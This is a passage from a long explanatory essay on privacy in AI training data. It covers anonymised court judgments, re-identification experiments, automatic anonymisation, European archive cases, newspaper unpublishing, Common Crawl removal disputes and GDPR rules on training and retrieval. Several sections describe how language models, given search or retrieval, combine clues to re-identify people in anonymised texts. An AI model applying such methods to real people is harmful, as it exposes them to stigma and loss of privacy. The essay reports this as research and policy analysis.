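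In another experiment, the researchers took about 500 paragraphs from American judgments that call someone Jane Doe or Jane Roe, and made 100 versions of the sentences with ordinary names instead. A model pretrained on Pile of Law favoured "Jane Doe" in these passages more strongly than a standard model did. The difference remained after they allowed for the model's slightly stronger preference for "Jane Doe" in general. They also ran a privacy filter designed for hospital records on the decisions of two boards that handle disability claims. It flagged nearly every decision, which suggests that a filter built for one kind of document can work badly on another.

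These experiments show that a model can learn part of a court's practice from the text alone, but not whether a developer should copy that practice. The immigration board treats a crime as a reason for naming someone, so a filter that followed it would probably leave Tarrowby's name in, while a German editor would usually take it out. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that American courts apply their standards for pseudonyms and sealing inconsistently, and a model trained on those decisions will learn the inconsistencies too. They present the experiments as demonstrations and say that the filters would need more work on unfamiliar text. They did not test whether a model trained on a corpus filtered this way would reveal less about people.

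They also left most names in their own dataset, because lawyers refer to cases by the parties' names. A filter that masked names would remove both the case and the judge from "In *Brown*, Justice Warren wrote." The team did check for social security numbers, try to keep search engines from indexing the data, much as CanLII does, and offer a way to request removal. Someone who wants a case taken out must normally ask the original source first, and the archive then copies the change.

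### What came after it

Pile of Law became a well-known legal dataset, but few model builders appear to have adopted its idea of a filter that imitates a court. Olmo 3, for example, does not use one on web pages. According to the survey *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (2023), a model trained on Pile of Law beat a general model on a legal reasoning task but did not beat a model trained only on case law.

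Later researchers have used court material in other ways. *PrivaCI-Bench* (2025) uses real privacy cases to test whether a finished model can tell if the law permits or prohibits what happened, without changing the model's training text. GPT-NL, the Dutch corpus with the masking software described earlier, includes Dutch judgments.

Newer filters mostly learn to recognise personal details from labelled examples. OpenAI (2026) trained its Privacy Filter on public and synthetic text, using a model from the GPT-5 family to label public text that had no labels. A filter like this can find a name, but its training examples don't include a judge's decision about whether to print it. *GuardianAgent* (2026) is closer to the aim of Pile of Law because it varies its output with the risk. In one passage about an appeal, it keeps the years of the hearings in lower-risk settings but replaces them with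 "a specific date" in a high-risk setting. It follows a policy that someone has given it, whereas Henderson and colleagues wanted to infer the policy from what courts had done.

### Can a model put the names back?

If models can work out who an anonymised judgment is about, anonymising it may not protect that person. Nyffenegger and colleagues tested this with the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which knows the real names and could check the guesses. They gave several models 7,673 rulings from 2019. Only two small models, trained on Swiss legal text, got any right, and they identified only one person. The researchers gave GPT-4 only the 50 rulings on which other models had made the most plausible guesses, and it kept replying that the person was not in the text. That may reflect OpenAI's privacy training more than a lack of knowledge.

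Models found it much easier to name people from Wikipedia pages than from court rulings. Given 10,000 biographies with the subject's name masked, GPT-4 got part of the name right in 71% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 52%. The gap is large even though the scoring was generous, with five guesses per model and "Max Orwell" counting as a match for "George Orwell". People with long Wikipedia pages appear many times in a training corpus, while the parties to a Swiss appeal may appear in a handful of news stories or none.

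The result changed when the models had the right news articles. Nyffenegger and colleagues identified the people in seven rulings by hand, collected roughly 100 related articles for each, and mixed in 1,000 unrelated ones. When the models could retrieve articles from this collection, GPT-3.5 named four of the seven people and GPT-4 named five, though each model gave a full name only once. The models had to combine clues from several articles because no single one was enough. Seven cases is a tiny sample, and the researchers had found many of the articles by searching for the person's name, which a real attacker wouldn't know.

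These models are now very old. A survey from August 2025, *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025), still cited the Swiss study for the view that the risk was low, but newer tests give less comfort:

- Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, used a 4-billion-parameter model on 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. With summaries, legal reports and synthetic articles to draw on, it recovered about 7% of direct identifiers such as names. With the original judgments in its database it recovered about 80%.
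- Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, gave current models web search and 822 synthetic interviews based on real people. The best identified about 48%. Software that masked names and other named entities helped little: at least one model still succeeded on 85% of a sample of interviews that models had been able to crack.
- In June 2026 two AI models worked out which American federal judge an anonymised disciplinary report was about, in roughly ten minutes. The blog post *A.I. helps re-identify anonymized data* (2026), quoting the legal news site Above the Law, explains how. The report mentioned a "District Attorney", which ruled out Florida, where local prosecutors have another title, and the models then narrowed the list with career dates and court dockets.

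None of these repeats the Swiss test. The people in Wen and Li's interviews had all put themselves online, and a federal judge has a public career to search, while a tenant in a rent dispute leaves much less public information. But the judge's case involved real court documents and off-the-shelf tools, so the 2023 finding can no longer be relied on for anyone with a public profile.

*Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text* (Evert, 2025) reports two experiments in Germany. In the first, six people spent up to 35 minutes on each of ten local court judgments and identified no private individual, though they made many wrong guesses. In the second, which used 17 better-known cases from regional courts, a few attempts succeeded, mostly because the press had covered the case. In a third German experiment, by Deuber, Keuchen and Christin, 54 law students tried to identify people in published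 judgments, and initials turned up in confirmed identifications almost four times as often as full omissions. This suggests that calling Edmund Tarrowby "Edmund T." protects him less than calling him "the defendant".

If a training corpus contains both an anonymised judgment and newspaper stories about the same case, the stories can be used to undo the anonymisation. The court can control only the judgment. In the often-quoted study that unmasked 84% of Swiss judgments in under an hour, researchers identified drug companies and medicines rather than people, according to Swissinfo's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements*.

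### Why 95% is not enough

Germany would need software to publish most of its judgments, since no court has the staff to anonymise them all by hand. A team at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg has worked on this since 2020. In *Wie robust ist die vollautomatische Anonymisierung von Gerichtsentscheidungen?*, Doan Dang and Werner (2026) explain that a score most language researchers would be pleased with is too low for this task. German courts issue about 1.5 million judgments a year, so software that failed on 5% of them would create 75,000 data protection cases. The team therefore aims for a recall (the share of sensitive passages the software finds) above 99% for direct identifiers.

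The calculation may be too optimistic, because recall is measured per passage and a judgment contains many. The team's higher-court judgments contain about 18 names, addresses and number plates each. If misses fell at random, 95% recall would leave at least one of these exposed in about 60% of judgments, and 99% recall in about 17%. In practice, misses cluster. In heise online's *AI anonymization of judgments only makes sense if it surpasses humans*, Stephanie Evert, who leads the team, gives the example of a witness called Wiese, which is also German for "meadow". The software did not recognise the word as a name and missed it throughout the judgment.

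Measuring recall this precisely requires nearly perfect answers to compare with, so at least five people annotated each judgment and another resolved their disagreements. The team first trained a model on local court judgments about rent and traffic, where it found 99% of direct identifiers. It then tried the model on higher courts, before and after further training on their judgments:

| Type of case in the higher regional courts | Recall before further training | Recall after |
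|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.35% | 99.29% |
| Construction | 96.53% | 99.05% |
| General civil | 94.82% | 98.72% |
| Capital investment | 96.55% | 98.72% |
| Traffic accidents | 97.09% | 98.58% |
| Arbitration | 96.93% | 98.46% |
| Commercial | 96.84% | 98.37% |
| Complaint proceedings | 96.08% | 97.93% |
| Family | 95.87% | 97.70% |
| Costs | 95.00% | 96.25% |
| Intellectual property | 83.38% | 92.75% |
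| All | 95.25% | 98.11% |

The project's final report, FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg's *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis „Automatische Anonymisierung von Gerichtsentscheidungen für E-Justice und Legal-Tech (AnGer)“*, gives better figures from a larger set of judgments, with recall above 99% in ten of the eleven areas. The exception is still intellectual property, where song titles and authors' names cause errors. Some apparent misses are also harmless. The team examined 117 judgments with exactly one recorded miss and found a real miss in only 19.

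Doan Dang and Werner call the automatic anonymisation of German judgments a solved problem, provided there is enough high-quality training data. Their claim is fair for names and addresses in the areas they trained on. But their model found and correctly labelled just 53% of indirect details, such as an occupation or the only red house in a village, and an AI model with search can use these to identify people. Berlin, Hamburg and Rhineland-Palatinate remain wary of such tools, partly because staff would still have to check every judgment. Evert replies that people overlook names more often than well-tested software does, and grow less careful as the software improves.

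Masking a general training corpus is harder than the Erlangen team's task. Their model's recall was more than three points lower on judgments from higher courts than on those from local courts, even though both sets came from the same country and were in the same language. A web corpus also contains gossip columns, forum posts and sports reports, and nobody has annotated each of these kinds of text five times.

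### Disputes over copying court records

Pressure to release more judgments is growing. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, argues that AI for the justice system will need complete, public legal data. In *KI-Instrumente zur Anonymisierung von Gerichtsentscheidungen weiterentwickeln!* (2026), the freedom-of-information commissioners (IFK) welcome AI anonymisation as a way to open up more decisions. Each release also gives others more to copy, and several who copied judgments have ended up in disputes.

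CanLII sued the legal chatbot company Caseway in November 2024, accusing it of copying its collection in bulk. The case concerns CanLII's rights in its database, not the people named in it. An English dispute does concern personal data. It involves Courtsdesk, a company that helped journalists follow cases in the magistrates' courts. In late 2025 the courts service told Courtsdesk to delete its archive, saying it had shared personal data with an AI company. Courtsdesk denied wrongdoing, and journalists objected to losing the archive.

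In Germany, a lawyer in financial trouble sued the free database openJur for republishing his name. A Berlin court had published a decision of May 2022 without removing the name, and openJur copied it. The lawyer noticed almost a year later and complained, then sued even though openJur removed his name within 20 minutes. On 9 May 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for openJur, though the lawyer could still appeal. The judges held that a publisher may trust a court's own text until someone points out an error, and that openJur's work counts as journalism because it selects decisions, requests them from courts and writes summaries.

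A developer that downloads every judgment on a server selects very little, so it could rely on the first of these reasons more easily than the second. It would also find it harder to respond to a complaint as openJur did. openJur had one page to correct, but a developer that had already trained on that page would have the lawyer's name in its stored corpus and perhaps in its model.

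## When newspapers remove names from their archives

The Berlin court should have removed the name of the lawyer who sued openJur, so he could point to a mistake. Most people who ask a newspaper to change an old story are objecting to a report that was accurate and lawful when it ran, because years later it is still the first thing anyone finds under their name. Belgian courts have ordered a newspaper to remove such a name, and some American papers now do it voluntarily. Whether this also keeps the name out of a language model depends on which remedy the paper chooses and on who copied the page beforehand.

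### The doctor in Le Soir's archive

In November 1994 the Belgian daily Le Soir ran about twenty lines on a series of fatal road accidents. It printed the full name of a driver who, under the influence of alcohol, had caused a crash that killed two people and injured three. He appears only as G. in the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023). G. was and still is a doctor. A court convicted him in 2000 and gave him a two-year suspended prison sentence. In 2006 he obtained rehabilitation, a Belgian court order that removes a conviction from the criminal record of someone who has behaved well since.

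Two years later Le Soir put its archive online for free, with every article back to 1989. A Google search for G.'s name now brought up the 1994 story first. He wrote to the paper three times in 2010, saying he feared losing his job or his patients. The paper refused to remove the article but asked Google to delist it, and said Google did not reply. Belgium's press council declined to hear his complaint, saying it raised no question of journalistic ethics.

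In 2012 G. sued, asking for his name to be replaced with the letter X or, if that proved impossible, for a no-index tag in the page's code, which tells search engines to leave the page out of their results. The Belgian courts ordered the replacement and awarded him one euro. Le Soir had argued that its database did not allow changes to archived articles, but it changed this one two weeks after receiving the appeal court's judgment. It added a note under the online version saying that anyone could ask for the original by email.

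The paper's publisher, Patrick Hurbain, then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the order violated freedom of expression. In July 2023 the court's Grand Chamber, its highest formation, rejected his complaint by twelve votes to five. It had never before upheld an order to alter an article that a news outlet had published lawfully and kept in its online archive.

The majority held that archives should, as a rule, remain authentic, reliable and complete. Someone who wants an article altered must show serious harm, and national courts must choose the remedy that achieves the person's aim while restricting the press least. But the majority accepted the Belgian courts' view that the article gave G. a "virtual criminal record" after the state had cleared his real one. Replacing his name left the rest of the article unchanged, and the original remained in the printed paper.

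Judge Carlo Ranzoni wrote the dissent, which four colleagues joined. He thought that G. had never proved serious harm, since the article had been online for two years before he complained. In Ranzoni's view, G. was mainly objecting to search results, so he should have gone to a search engine first, and a court should alter an archive only as a last resort. Ranzoni also gave little weight to the surviving print copy, because many newspapers no longer have a print edition. He warned that if people could have old stories changed, editors would start leaving names out of new ones. He wanted the court to protect a "right to remember".

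Judge Frédéric Krenc, who voted with the majority, answered part of this in a separate opinion. Le Soir had itself asked Google to delist the article, without success, and had opposed no-index tags in the Belgian courts, so it could hardly complain that nobody had used a milder remedy. Readers could still find the article by searching for anything except the doctor's name. Krenc added that the ruling doesn't oblige publishers to anonymise their archives systematically, only to weigh a case when someone asks.

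Delisting would have worked for G. much as replacing his name with "X" did, at least on Google, but crawlers could still have read his name on the page.

### Why two convicted murderers stayed named

Five years earlier the same court had let archives keep the names in a much more serious case. In 1993 a German court sentenced two half-brothers to life in prison for murdering a popular actor. As their release approached in 2007, they sued to have their names removed from old reports that were still online. These included a radio transcript and a file of articles from the magazine Der Spiegel, one of which described one man's childhood in a broken family and a children's home.

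The Hamburg courts agreed with the men, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned their decisions. In *M.L. and W.W. v. Germany* (2018), seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that the reversal had not violated the men's right to private life.

In the Belgian case, the court set out the seven criteria it now uses for deciding whether to alter archives. In 2018 it used criteria developed for newly published stories, but the facts of both cases fit the newer list.

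| Criterion | The Belgian doctor | The German half-brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the information | A fatal drink-driving accident, reported in one short item | The murder of a famous man, reported widely |
| Time since the events | 16 years from the article to his first request | About 14 years from their conviction to their lawsuits |
| Present interest of the information | At most a statistic in a debate on road safety | Continuing interest in the crime and in attempts to reopen the case |
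| How well known the person is, and conduct since | Unknown, and avoided publicity | Known from the trial, and sent documents to journalists in 2004 |
| Harm from keeping it online | Patients and colleagues could find a conviction that was no longer on his record | Harder to return to society, but they had sought press attention themselves |
| How easy it is to find | Free, and first in Google's results for his name | In sections for old news, some of it for subscribers or paying readers |
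| Effect on the press | One name replaced, with the print version intact | A risk that outlets would stop keeping archives or would leave out names |

The gravity of the crime and the men's contact with the press explain much of the difference, and the European court's role explains some of the rest. The court checks whether national courts weighed the right factors rather than deciding such cases afresh, and it needs strong reasons to overrule them. It left the German result standing in 2018 and the Belgian one in 2023, so the two judgments together set limits on what national courts may choose rather than a rule for every archive.

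Two of the reasons for leaving the half-brothers' names online apply poorly to language models. The German judges reasoned that people would find the archived reports only by looking for them, unlike the prime-time television programme behind the 1973 ruling on prisoners close to release. With a chatbot, a user only has to type in a name. The other reason was that readers had to pay, which limited the audience, but a paywall doesn't always stop a crawler.

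The broadcasters and publishers also said they could not keep checking their archives for stories that had become unlawful. Der Spiegel's online archive held about a million documents, and some 1,500 more arrived each week. The men had asked only for checks on request, but the European Court of Human Rights accepted that weighing each request could lead newsrooms to keep less in their archives.

### Google Spain and the start of delisting

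The remedy that Ranzoni preferred goes back to *Google Spain*, a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union from May 2014. Mario Costeja González had found that a Google search for his name led to old notices in a Spanish newspaper about the forced sale of property to cover his debts. The court held that a search engine may have to remove such links from the results for a person's name if the information is no longer relevant and the public has no overriding interest in it. This can apply even when the page is lawful, and the newspaper did not have to change its pages.

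The European Court of Human Rights has since explained why a search engine and a newspaper can have different duties towards the same person. Publishing news is central to what freedom of expression protects. A search engine's main purpose, the court said in the German case, is to help people find whatever information exists about someone and build a profile of them. A chatbot answering "Who is Edmund Tarrowby?" does something similar.

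### American papers that do it voluntarily

In the United States, constitutional protection for the press makes an order like the Belgian one unlikely. But some American newspapers have gone further than European courts require. Chris Quinn, who edits Cleveland.com and the Cleveland Plain Dealer, began what he called a right-to-be-forgotten experiment in July 2018. At first the site offered to remove names from older stories about minor crimes if a court had expunged the record, according to iMediaEthics' *Cleveland.com's new 'right to be forgotten' program removes names*.

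According to EMEA Tribune's *US newspapers are deleting old crime stories, offering subjects a ‘clean slate’*, the newspaper won't remove names from stories about violence, sex offences, crimes against children or corruption, and it treats police officers as public officials. The incident should be at least four years old, though editors make exceptions. In an early case, a drunken teenager had broken part of a cemetery monument and was applying for jobs years later. Quinn removed his name and showed the decision to colleagues as a model.

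By February 2021 Quinn and a committee of editors had considered hundreds of requests and granted about 80%, according to *Who Deserves to Have Their Past Mistakes “Forgotten”?* (2021). Some were hard to decide. GBH's *From Cleveland to Boston, Newsrooms Revisit Old Stories* (2021) describes a woman who asked the paper to remove her late nephew's name from a story about accusations that had come to nothing. Quinn agreed but wasn't sure he was right, saying, "We don't have best practices."

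A removal programme that relies on requests helps only people who have heard of it. In December 2020 Cleveland.com received $200,000 from Google to build software that would search its archive for police photographs and reports of minor crimes, so that editors could act before anyone complained. EMEA Tribune reports that the work was painstaking but led to thousands of removals. This approach is closer to what a corpus curator would need than anything the European courts have ordered, because it starts with the archive rather than a complaint.

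The Boston Globe launched its Fresh Start programme in January 2021. Its editor, Brian McGrory, said the paper had never meant a short, minor story to affect an ordinary person's future, and thought such stories had disproportionately hurt people of colour. The committee that reviews requests sets an especially high bar for public figures and serious crimes, according to Fortune (2021). By September 2021 it had seen about 75 requests and acted on about half, often by removing a name or hiding the story from search results, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Into Oblivion* (2021). The committee helped a man whom police had accused, about ten years earlier, of kicking the door of a cash machine. Prosecutors had dropped the charges, but the Globe had printed his name. The committee turned down a big property developer who wanted a negative story removed from search results.

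The Bangor Daily News in Maine uses a lighter remedy, leaving the old crime story on its site but removing it from Google, which supplies 97% of the site's search traffic. It also deletes its own social media posts about the story where it can. The managing editor, Dan MacLeod, handles most requests himself. They mostly concern arrests that the paper does not seem to have followed up. The same lack of follow-up led the Associated Press to stop naming suspects in minor stories.

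Portland's Oregonian provides the most detailed later figures. Since 2021 it has considered requests to remove a police photograph, remove a name, delete a story, or ask Google to drop the story. By early 2025 its committee had approved 56 requests in full and 11 in part and had refused 29, so about 70% of applicants got at least some of what they asked for. The committee refused an educator who had a court expunge a minor harassment case, because further reporting suggested that he had dodged allegations of sexual misconduct for years.

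The rates in Cleveland, Boston and Portland are hard to compare because each paper has its own rules, and people with no chance of approval may apply more often to one paper than to another. All these numbers, even Cleveland.com's thousands of removals, are tiny compared with the number of articles in Common Crawl's news archive.

Deborah Dwyer, a former newsroom executive, has studied these policies across the country. She found that editors disagreed about whether altering an archive was ever ethical. Some papers quietly deleted whole articles, while others refused to consider any request. In 2020 she asked 1,350 American adults how they would view a news organisation that had removed information from its archive. About 29% said positively, 33% said negatively, and 37% were neutral. Two-thirds thought that news organisations should put the public's right to know above reducing harm to individuals.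 Most wanted the option of having information about themselves removed, but also wanted to keep reading about other people.

That preference resembles the main objection to unpublishing, which is that it damages the public record. But the case for unpublishing can also be strong. A Boston housing advocate told Columbia Journalism Review about a client who nearly lost a flat when the landlord searched for the client's name. The client's official record was clean, and a newspaper article was the only remaining trace of the offence.

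### Copies that outlast the correction

While studying the Chattanooga Times Free Press, Dwyer asked its editors what they meant when they told someone they had taken a story down, and whether that included the searchable PDF of the printed page on the paper's site, the apps that carried its stories, and the LexisNexis database. She said "it's not just an overpromise, it's a lie" if a paper promises to take something down and leaves those copies.

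Le Soir had trouble keeping even one name out of its online archive. The paper anonymised the doctor's article in November 2014. In late 2021, while the case was before the Grand Chamber, the Belgian government and G. found that the full version was available again through the search box on the paper's site. G. accused the paper of complying at first and then putting the named version back. Le Soir anonymised the article again in January 2022 and now limits its archive to subscribers. Although Google no longer listed the full version, a crawler following links around the site in 2021 could have collected the name, seven years after the court order.

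Common Crawl keeps far more old pages than any newspaper does. Each release records the web as it stood at the time, and developers such as the Olmo 3 team still use old releases. Blocking the crawler or joining an opt-out registry keeps a publisher's site out of later crawls, but the publisher has to ask Common Crawl to remove pages it has already collected.

On 29 April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, a trade body for publishers, complained in a letter that Common Crawl had neither removed older content from the alliance's members nor confirmed that it would do so soon. According to the letter, *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026), some members had sent removal requests more than two and a half years earlier with no result. The alliance pointed out that Common Crawl's terms allow it to remove any crawled content at any time for any reason. Among other things, the alliance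 asked Common Crawl to delete a publisher's content swiftly on request and to ban the use of its archive for AI without permission.

According to Search Engine Land, the lawyers behind the June cease and desist letter from another trade body, Digital Content Next, alleged that Common Crawl had told some publishers it was complying but later said that technical costs and delays prevented full removal.

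Common Crawl replies that it has answered every request and made the changes "to the extent technically possible". It has a small team and an archive of many petabytes (millions of gigabytes), and it says it never claimed the work was instant or complete. Part of the difficulty is that it packs pages from many websites into large files and publishes a separate index of where each page is. A newspaper's text may still be in those files even if a search of the index finds no pages from it, because Common Crawl says such a result reflects how it generates its indexes, not what it stores. To check a deletion, someone would have to look inside the files.

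So a publisher that asks for removal can't count on it happening quickly, and may struggle to tell whether it has happened. Even a complete deletion wouldn't affect copies of the release that developers had already downloaded.

Web archives meant for human readers raise the same problem on a smaller scale. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves dated copies of pages, so it may still have a story as it appeared before the newspaper removed a name. *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* (Lozo, 2026) reports that these and other outlets now block it from saving their pages, to stop AI developers from using the copies. Blocking the archive does not by itself delete the copies it has already saved.

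### What each remedy reaches

Suppose Tarrowby's local paper ran its report on the church roof in 2012, Common Crawl copied the page in 2016 and 2021, and a developer trained a model on those releases. In 2026, Tarrowby asks for help. The table shows what each remedy would do if nobody took any further step.

| Remedy | A future crawl | A crawl already stored | A model already trained | Live retrieval |
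|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delisting by a search engine | Still collects his name | No change | No change | That engine hides the page from searches for his name; other engines and other search terms can still find it |
| No-index tag | Usually still collects his name | No change | No change | Engines that obey the tag hide the page from every search |
| Removal of the name | Collects the story without his name | No change | No change | Finds the story without his name, once the index is up to date |
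| Deletion of the story | Finds nothing at that address | No change | No change | Finds nothing at that address, once the index is up to date |

Delisting is the narrowest remedy. Its effect depends on which search engine a chatbot uses, and G. gave as one reason for suing the newspaper instead that there are several engines. Delisting also covers only searches for the name. If a user asks who stole the lead from the church roof, the chatbot may search for the church, find the report and name Edmund Tarrowby.

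A no-index tag also keeps the page out of search results for the church, but it is meant for search engines. Unlike robots.txt, it doesn't instruct crawlers to stay away, so a crawler collecting training data can still copy the page unless its operator chooses to treat the tag as a refusal. The Bangor Daily News programme may well stop a landlord from finding an old arrest on Google, but while the story stays on the site with the name in it, later training corpora can include the story and the name.

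Removing the name or deleting the story changes only the newspaper's own page. Other websites may still have copies, and live searches and future crawls can find them. None of the four remedies changes a stored crawl or a trained model, because neither a newspaper nor a search engine controls them. Whoever holds the crawl would have to delete the page from it, and removing facts from a trained model is a separate, harder problem.

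For a new corpus built from old releases, removing Tarrowby's name from the story may protect him more than deleting the story. When pages are near-copies, the Olmo 3 filter is meant to keep the newest. If the paper replaces "Edmund Tarrowby" with "a man" and Common Crawl copies the page again, the new version will differ from the old ones by only a few words. The filter may treat all three as near-copies and keep the one without his name. If the paper deletes the story instead, there is no newer version, and a copy with his name survives. Nobody designed the filter to protect people, and it could fail to do so if the paper rewrote the story heavily or moved it to another site.

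This accidental protection also depends on the crawler returning after the name is removed. In April 2026, the News/Media Alliance asked Common Crawl to add Boston Globe Media and other publishers to its opt-out registry. Advance Publications, whose local papers include the Plain Dealer and the Oregonian, had already opted out. If Common Crawl honours those requests, it will not collect new versions of articles when these papers remove names. Unless it also deletes the copies it already has, its latest copy of each such article will still name the person.

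## Two plans to train models on newspaper archives

A publisher that blocks Common Crawl can still license its archive to an AI company. The company then gets the stories from the publisher's own files, so paywalls and robots.txt don't block its access. Lawyers have mostly treated these licences as a copyright question, but the archives also name people like Tarrowby, who have no say in the deal. In Italy, the data protection authority acted on behalf of such people, and an agreement with OpenAI stalled. In the Netherlands, a publicly funded project licensed articles from most of the country's news publishers and used software to replace people's names before training.

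### The warning to GEDI

GEDI publishes la Repubblica and La Stampa, two of Italy's main newspapers. In September 2024 it announced a partnership to bring its journalism to ChatGPT users, according to Reuters' *Italian watchdog warns publisher GEDI against sharing data with OpenAI*. The agreement also covered using GEDI's articles, including the personal data in them, to train AI and improve services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim ruling in GPDP investigation into agreements between GEDI Gruppo Editoriale*.

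Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued a formal warning on 27 November 2024 and announced it two days later. DataGuidance's *Italy* lists five companies in the GEDI group that received it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an authority can warn a company that its plans would probably break the rules, but the warning carries no fine.

The Garante stressed that a newspaper archive contains a great deal of personal information, since it holds the stories of millions of people. The Garante also criticized GEDI's risk assessment, MLex reports. According to Bouché and Steketee, its legal objections were to GEDI's grounds for sharing the data and to what GEDI told the people the data was about.

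The GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. GEDI relied on "legitimate interest", which lets an organisation use data without consent if it has a good enough reason and the person's interests don't outweigh it. GEDI said its interest was in journalism and new ways of distributing news, and did not mention the licence fee. The Garante did not see how GEDI's own interests could justify using the data to train a model.

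For some kinds of data, a legitimate interest isn't enough. The GDPR generally forbids using information about someone's health, religion or sexual orientation unless a specific exception applies. It also forbids using data on criminal convictions and offences unless EU or national law authorises it. If Tarrowby had stolen the lead in Turin, this second rule would apply to the report of his fine, even if the newspaper had printed it lawfully.

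GEDI planned to tell people about its agreement with OpenAI through its privacy policy. The Garante objected that such policies address visitors to a website, and the people in the stories may never visit it. A man who appeared in La Stampa once in 1998, for example, would have no reason to read the policy.

GEDI replied that the licence was meant to support "developing new and innovative ways to make editorial content accessible" through AI tools. When Bouché and Steketee published their study in August 2026, the deal was still temporarily suspended, and they had asked the Garante about the status of its investigation.

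The Garante warned GEDI about reusing its newspapers' stories, not about printing them. The Canadian court similarly held in the Globe24h case that copying a lawfully published judgment for a new purpose could break privacy law.

### The exemption for journalism

Reporters don't need a thief's consent to write about the theft. The GDPR requires EU countries to exempt journalism from many of its rules where this is necessary to protect freedom of expression. A publisher might therefore argue that licensing its archive to an AI company is part of its journalism.

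The EU's Court of Justice defines journalism broadly. An activity can qualify if its purpose is to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public, in any medium and whether or not it makes a profit. The court even left open whether a Finnish service that sent people's tax data by text message could qualify. But the purpose must be solely journalistic, and the court held in *Google Spain* that a search engine does not meet that requirement.

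Bouché and Steketee conclude that the exemption does not cover pretraining or, in most cases, fine-tuning. A developer trains on news articles because they are well-written text, and the resulting model may be used to write computer code or advertising. Anything it learns about current events is incidental. The Dutch data protection authority has similarly observed that general-purpose models aren't only for distributing news.

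With retrieval, the chatbot fetches an article to tell the user what it reports. Bouché and Steketee think this could count as journalism, especially if editors had a real influence on the deal. The legal scholar Sarah Eskens would probably disagree, since she argues that the exemption exists so that journalists aren't afraid to write and publish, and that distributing finished news does not need it. Bouché and Steketee support their view with the Finnish case and human rights rulings that protect news archives. Even if they are right about retrieval, the exemption does not cover training.

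The journalism exemption might not have helped GEDI much anyway, because each country decides which rules to lift. Some German states don't even require journalists to have a legal basis, while Dutch law requires one but lifts the duty to inform people. Italian law seems to lift neither requirement, so the Garante could have raised the same two objections even if the licence had counted as journalism.

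### Training and retrieval under the ordinary rules

Without the exemption, a publisher and an AI company must normally show a legitimate interest. The interest must be real, the use must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people in the articles must not outweigh it. Bouché and Steketee think retrieval can pass this test but training probably can't.

| Question | Training on an archive | Retrieval from an archive |
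|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the data? | The publisher until it hands the articles over, then the developer | Both, jointly |
| Is it necessary for distributing news? | No, because retrieval can do the job | Yes |
| Could people in the stories expect it? | Hardly | Yes, much as they expect search engines to list the articles |
| What happens after a correction? | The model may keep the old version | The next answer can use the new version |
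| Could the journalism exemption apply? | Almost certainly not | Possibly |

A developer could say it wants to improve its model in general, which retrieval doesn't do. Bouché and Steketee accept that training might be necessary for that purpose, but think it would still fail when weighed against people's interests. A model can memorise sensitive details and reproduce them in settings that have nothing to do with the news. Older models also stay in use after newer ones come out, and developers have a reason to reuse a good archive for the next model.

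The preference for retrieval makes most sense for someone who wants a mistake corrected. Retrieval helps Tarrowby less, because he complains that an accurate story is too easy to find. A model trained on the story may not retain his name, but a search for his name will probably find the story every time. Bouché and Steketee concede that a chatbot has more impact than a printed or paywalled article, but say the law should treat retrieval like an ordinary search engine. On that view, Tarrowby would need something like delisting. Retrieval also makes the publisher jointly liable for what the AI company does with the articles, which may make training more attractive to publishers.

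Several regulators are more open to training. The French and Spanish authorities accept that legitimate interest can justify it. The Dutch authority calls this the "only possible basis" for general-purpose models, provided developers meet the GDPR's other requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this basis into the GDPR, together with an exception for some sensitive data. Bouché and Steketee expect the change to make little difference because developers would still have to show necessity and weigh people's interests.

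### Does the model itself contain personal data?

Even if a developer broke the law by training on Tarrowby's story, the finished model might not contain his data. If his data is in the model, he can ask the developer to erase it, and anyone who installs a copy also has duties towards him. Otherwise, he can object only to the training text and to particular answers.

In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models don't store personal data. It reasoned that training breaks names into tokens, and the model keeps only numbers that describe how tokens relate to one another. None of these numbers identifies anyone, unlike a passport number or an internet address. It added that a correct name in an answer doesn't prove the model stored it, and that attacks to extract training data generally take disproportionate effort. Unlawful training could still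 lead to penalties for the developer, but would not by itself make it unlawful for others to use the model.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, disagreed in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It held that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. To claim anonymity, a developer must show that there is only an insignificant chance of either someone extracting personal data about people in the training data from the model or someone getting such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators decide case by case and may examine reports of code reviews, according to Fortune's *Europe's privacy watchdogs tell AI companies what they must do to avoid* (2024). Fortune adds that big AI companies don't usually claim their models are anonymous.

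The Hamburg authority puts more weight on the form in which a model stores information, while the Board puts more weight on whether anyone can extract it. The Board's approach is more convincing. A compressed photograph of a face is also a string of numbers, none of which looks like a face, but the right program can reconstruct the picture. Hannah Ruschemeier notes in *Generative AI and data protection* (2025) that researchers have experimentally extracted personal and sensitive information about individuals from language models.

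How much a model retains also varies from person to person. In the Swiss experiments, models were far better at naming people from Wikipedia biographies than from court rulings. A model can therefore contain a politician's biography without containing anything retrievable about Tarrowby. Under the Board's test, a model isn't anonymous if the politician's data can be extracted from it, but Tarrowby would still struggle to show that the model holds anything about him.

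### GPT-NL and the Dutch publishers

Much of this dispute no longer matters if a developer removes personal details before training. GPT-NL, a Dutch and English model, is the clearest attempt to do this with newspapers. The research institute TNO is building it with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, which runs computing services for Dutch universities. The Dutch government has provided 13.5 million euros.

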